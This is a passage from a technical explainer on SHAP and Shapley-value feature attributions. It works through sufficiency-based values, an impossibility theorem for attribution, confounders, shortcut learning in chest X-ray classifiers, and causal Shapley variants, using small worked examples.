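Huang and Marques-Silva doubted in 2023 that anyone could repair the values by redefining the game, at least without giving up fast computation for the class of models they studied. Their group has since tried. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the value function, not Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) implements a replacement modelled on measures of voting power:

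$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops the same approach for other ways of weighting coalitions. For the day-and-night model, the old and new Shapley values are:

| Input explained | Value function | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
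| (1,0,1) | average output | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1,0,1) | sufficiency | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | average output | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1,1,1) | sufficiency | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Adding an input to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out. An input's value is therefore zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. However, the values no longer show whether an input raised or lowered the score, and they don't divide the score among the inputs. They always add up to 1, however far the model's output is from the average. A model with a continuous output also needs a tolerance for how large a change counts as a different prediction.

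The rule works poorly for photographs because a set of pixels passes only if it guarantees the class however the other pixels are filled in, even with a large cat beside the dog. If only the complete photograph passes, all pixels get the same value and the map is blank.

Létoffé and colleagues offer a version that checks only a sample of inputs. If the sample consists of real photographs, a few pixels may rule out every other photograph in it, and those pixels would then count as sufficient even if they show a patch of sky. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same weakness in conditional values estimated by exact matching.

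Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST digits. They gave nuSHAP the same samples of masked inputs that SHAP had used, then measured how well the tools' rankings agreed on the five most important inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement on the tabular datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. On 20 MNIST images, the average rounded to 0.0, and the highest agreement for any one image was 0.06.

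The conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools is too strong, because the tables give an average of 0.84 for one dataset. The MNIST result is also less dramatic than it looks, because two maps could highlight the same stroke of a digit and still have different pixels in their top five out of 784. The experiment shows that the methods measure different things, but showing which is more useful would take another test.

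### Would altering the region change the output by its value?

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the classifier's "dog" score is 1 if at least one of them is visible. Another classifier recognises handshakes, and its score is 1 only if both hands are visible. In each photograph, the two regions have Shapley values of 1/2:

| | Two dogs (either is enough) | Two hands (both needed) |
|---|---|---|
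| Score with neither region visible | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one visible | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Value of each region | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change from hiding one region | 0 | −1 |
| Change from hiding both | −1 | −1 |

Hiding one dog doesn't change the score, and hiding one hand removes all of it, so neither effect equals the region's Shapley value of 1/2. With ten dogs or ten hands that follow the same rules, each region's Shapley value is 1/10, but hiding one still lowers the score by 0 for the dogs and by 1 for the hands.

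What a reader expects from "removing this region" is the leave-one-out value, which Naudot and colleagues also call the counterfactual value. A Shapley value averages this effect with the effects in smaller coalitions. For two regions, the difference is half of their interaction $I$, the joint effect minus the two separate ones:

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})=\phi_1+\tfrac12 I.$$

The interaction is −1 for the dogs and +1 for the hands, so the effects are 0 and 1. In the dog photograph that the partition explainer split into halves, the left half had a value of 0.66 and the interaction was 0.12. Hiding the left half therefore lowers the score by its value plus half the interaction, $0.66+0.06=0.72$, from 0.92 to 0.20.

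When the partition explainer splits a block while everything outside it is visible, it runs the model with each of the block's two parts hidden in turn. These runs often include the one needed to measure the effect of hiding a particular region, but SHAP's map averages their scores with others. A user who wants that effect should therefore run the model separately with only that region hidden and report the result, together with the replacement used.

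### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that this problem goes beyond unlucky examples. The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness (another name for efficiency) and linearity (additivity extended to weighted sums of models), including SHAP and integrated gradients. For a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

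A classifier with one input shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the brightness of a region, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the photograph have $x=0.5$. Compare two models:

$$A(x)=x,\qquad B(x)=\min(4x,\;1-x).$$

Models $A$ and $B$ both output 0 when the region is black and 0.5 for the photograph, so with a black fill the region's Shapley value is 0.5 in both. But making the region slightly brighter raises the output of $A$ and lowers the output of $B$. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 for both, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in output, and here there is only one input.

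Suppose someone uses the attribution to guess whether brightening would raise the score. Since the attributions are identical, the person must answer "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both models. The answer is right with probability $p$ for $A$ and $1-p$ for $B$, so its average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

When there are several regions, we can add to any model a term that depends only on region $j$. The term is zero when the region looks roughly as it does in the photograph, and $t$ when it is black. With a black fill, adding this term changes the Shapley value of region $j$ by $-t$ and leaves the other values the same, because Shapley values are linear in the model. By choosing $t$, we can therefore give region $j$ any value without changing how the model responds to small changes in the photograph.

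This also explains the condition about rich model classes. If we knew the model was linear, we could rule out such a term, and dividing a region's value by the region's distance from the fill colour would give the exact effect of brightening it. This agrees with Günther and colleagues' result for shallow decision trees.

The partition explainer is complete, and it is also linear if the tree is fixed and the explainer works through all of it. Under a limited budget, the order of refinement depends on the model, so linearity no longer holds exactly. Neither property helps with the two brightness models, because the explainer runs a model only on masked versions of the photograph, and any two models that give the same outputs on all of these versions get the same map.

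The theorem is about the worst case within a class of models. It rules out a general guarantee that Shapley values support conclusions about other quantities, such as the effect of a small change. Attributions may still be useful for some trained networks, since many may respond more regularly than $B$. The theorem also doesn't cast doubt on a Shapley value as an average of measured contributions.

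### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They report that this can do better than more complex attribution methods. For the X-ray marker, the question could be how often the classification changes when somebody replaces the marker with one from another hospital.

Suppose a user tries 100 replacements and the classification changes 12 times. The estimate is 12%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.12\cdot0.88/100}\approx 3$ percentage points. This takes 100 model runs, a fifth of the partition explainer's default budget. A clinician can check what the result means.

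The method requires the user to suspect the marker already, so a map may still help in choosing what to test. If the edited pictures look unlike any real X-ray, the test measures how the classifier reacts to strange pictures, as an explanation with a crude masker does.

### Does the region's content cause the label?

Janzing and colleagues explicitly limit their causal claim to the algorithm. They note that outside the computer, the attribute that the model predicts may cause the features. This is normally the case for images. A dog causes the brown pixels in a photograph, and a disease causes a shadow on an X-ray, so erasing the shadow from the file does not affect the disease.

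Reading the values as causes is more tempting with tabular data, because someone could change a customer's discount or a patient's blood pressure. Dillon and colleagues warn against it in an article in SHAP's documentation. In their simulated data on software subscriptions, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, but the bugs don't cause the renewals. Customers who need the product use it more, which makes them both report more bugs and renew more often.

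Such a hidden common cause is called a confounder, and it can reverse the sign of an effect. Let $U$ be a customer's need for the product, with variance 1. Let the number of reported bugs, measured from its average, be $B=U+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance 0.25. Suppose the tendency to renew is $R=2U-B$, so each additional bug lowers it by 1. If the data contain $B$ but not $U$, the best linear prediction of $R$ has the coefficient

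$$\frac{\text{Cov}(R,B)}{\text{Var}(B)}=\frac{2\cdot1-1.25}{1.25}=0.6 .$$

A customer with one more bug than average gets a SHAP value of +0.6 for bugs, but causing that customer one more bug would lower the tendency to renew by 1. The model has only one input, so no masker or grouping could correct this. The value accurately describes the model, and the model accurately predicts renewals as long as nobody interferes with the number of bugs.

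### Shortcuts in X-ray classifiers

Medical images can contain similar confounders. Suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 chest X-rays to a database, and each prints its own marker on its images. At hospital A, 80% of the X-rays come from patients with the disease, and at hospital B, 10% do. A classifier that ignores the lungs and outputs 0.8 for A's marker and 0.1 for B's classifies 1,700 of the 2,000 X-rays correctly, or 85%. If a third hospital uses A's marker on all its X-rays and 20% of its patients have the disease, the classifier labels every patient as ill and is correct for about 20% of them.

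In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that the networks they examined relied on confounding factors instead of signs of COVID-19, so they appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. Testing in another hospital can miss this problem, because the same shortcut may also work there.

In the invented example, marginal values reveal the shortcut, while conditional values partly hide it. We assume that the lungs show the disease perfectly, and consider an ill patient from hospital A. The base value is 0.45. If only the diseased lungs are visible, the probability that the patient comes from hospital A is $0.8/(0.8+0.1)=8/9$, so the expected output is about 0.72.

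| Value function | Marker | Lungs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| conditional | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

With conditional filling, the lungs get about two fifths of the credit for the output of a classifier that ignores them. A radiologist could easily take this as a sign that the classifier works as intended.

Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is much harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on artefacts they had added to the images, then asked whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know about the artefacts. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that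 a network did not use.

A map is poorly suited to showing artefacts that have no location. If a classifier uses the picture's average brightness, each of sixteen equally bright squares gets 1/16 of the credit under a black fill, and the map is a uniform pale red. If the artefact is blur, SHAP's blurring masker adds it to every hidden region. Revealing an already blurred background then hardly changes the picture, so the background gets almost no credit.

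### Shapley values with a causal graph

Some versions of the Shapley value use knowledge of which inputs cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* by Heskes and colleagues defines the game as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid \text{do}(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

This looks like the formula of Janzing and colleagues, but here the true features are set in the world, so the change spreads to everything they cause. If smoking damages the lungs, setting "smoker" also changes the distribution of the hidden lung measurements. In Janzing and colleagues' version, it would change only one of the model's inputs.

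*Asymmetric Shapley values* by Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020) keeps the conditional value function but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom.

Return to the two coins that always land the same way, but now suppose that the first coin causes the second. The table gives the values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the prediction at (1,1):

| Version | Model uses only $X_1$ | Model uses only $X_2$ |
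|---|---|---|
| marginal | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| causal | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| asymmetric | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |

The causal version credits an input the model ignores only if that input affects one the model uses. The asymmetric version gives all the credit to the root cause, whichever input the model uses. This could suit an investigator who wants to know where a difference in predictions began, but it would not show which input the model uses.

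Asymmetric values require a causal order of the inputs, which may be partial. Causal values also require knowing whether any remaining dependence comes from a common cause or from mutual influence, because the two can give different values. If a hidden common cause makes the coins agree, setting one does not affect the other, and the causal values are the same as the marginal ones.

Raskutti and colleagues show that an input gets a causal value of zero if setting it never changes the expected output, whichever other inputs are also set. An input that has no effect when set alone can still get a nonzero value. For example, if a model outputs 1 when two independent fair coins differ and 0 when they match, setting one coin leaves the expected output at 1/2. Setting both coins to 1 makes the output 0, so each coin gets a value of −1/4.

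Both versions explain $f(X)$, the model's output, so neither turns a predictive model into a causal one. In the subscription example, increasing the number of bugs by one raises the model's prediction by 0.6, so the causal Shapley value is still +0.6 and still has the wrong sign for anyone who wants to increase renewals. Correcting it requires data on $U$, an experiment, or some other way to estimate the effect of bugs on renewals.

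Pixels rarely have a useful causal graph. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related because they depend on the same object, light and camera, which are common causes outside the image, and not because one pixel causes another. If all dependence between pixels has this origin, causal Shapley values are the same as marginal ones and involve the same unrealistic mixtures that marginal filling creates. In the X-ray example, the marker and the lungs are likewise related because different hospitals treat different patients, and editing one leaves the other unchanged.

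A graph of objects or conditions would be more informative, since it could include the hospital, the disease, the marker and the shadow on the lungs. But the Shapley values would then describe these variables, and computing the values would require a way to produce realistic X-rays with one of those variables changed.

### What grouping can and cannot add

Grouping correlated regions into one block can prevent shifts of credit between them from changing the block's total. In the X-ray example, a block containing the marker and the lungs has a total of 0.35 under both the marginal and the conditional value function. But that total doesn't show whether the classifier used the disease or the marker. The same ambiguity arises unintentionally when a small evaluation budget leaves a printed marker in the same rectangle as part of a lung.

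A partition tree also contains no information about causes. Like the asymmetric version, it limits the orders in which inputs can appear, but it only requires the members of a block to appear together. At every split, it gives equal weight to showing either part first, so it cannot represent one part causing the other. A tree that pairs the coins allows both orders, and the conditional values remain 1/4 and 1/4 whichever coin is the cause.
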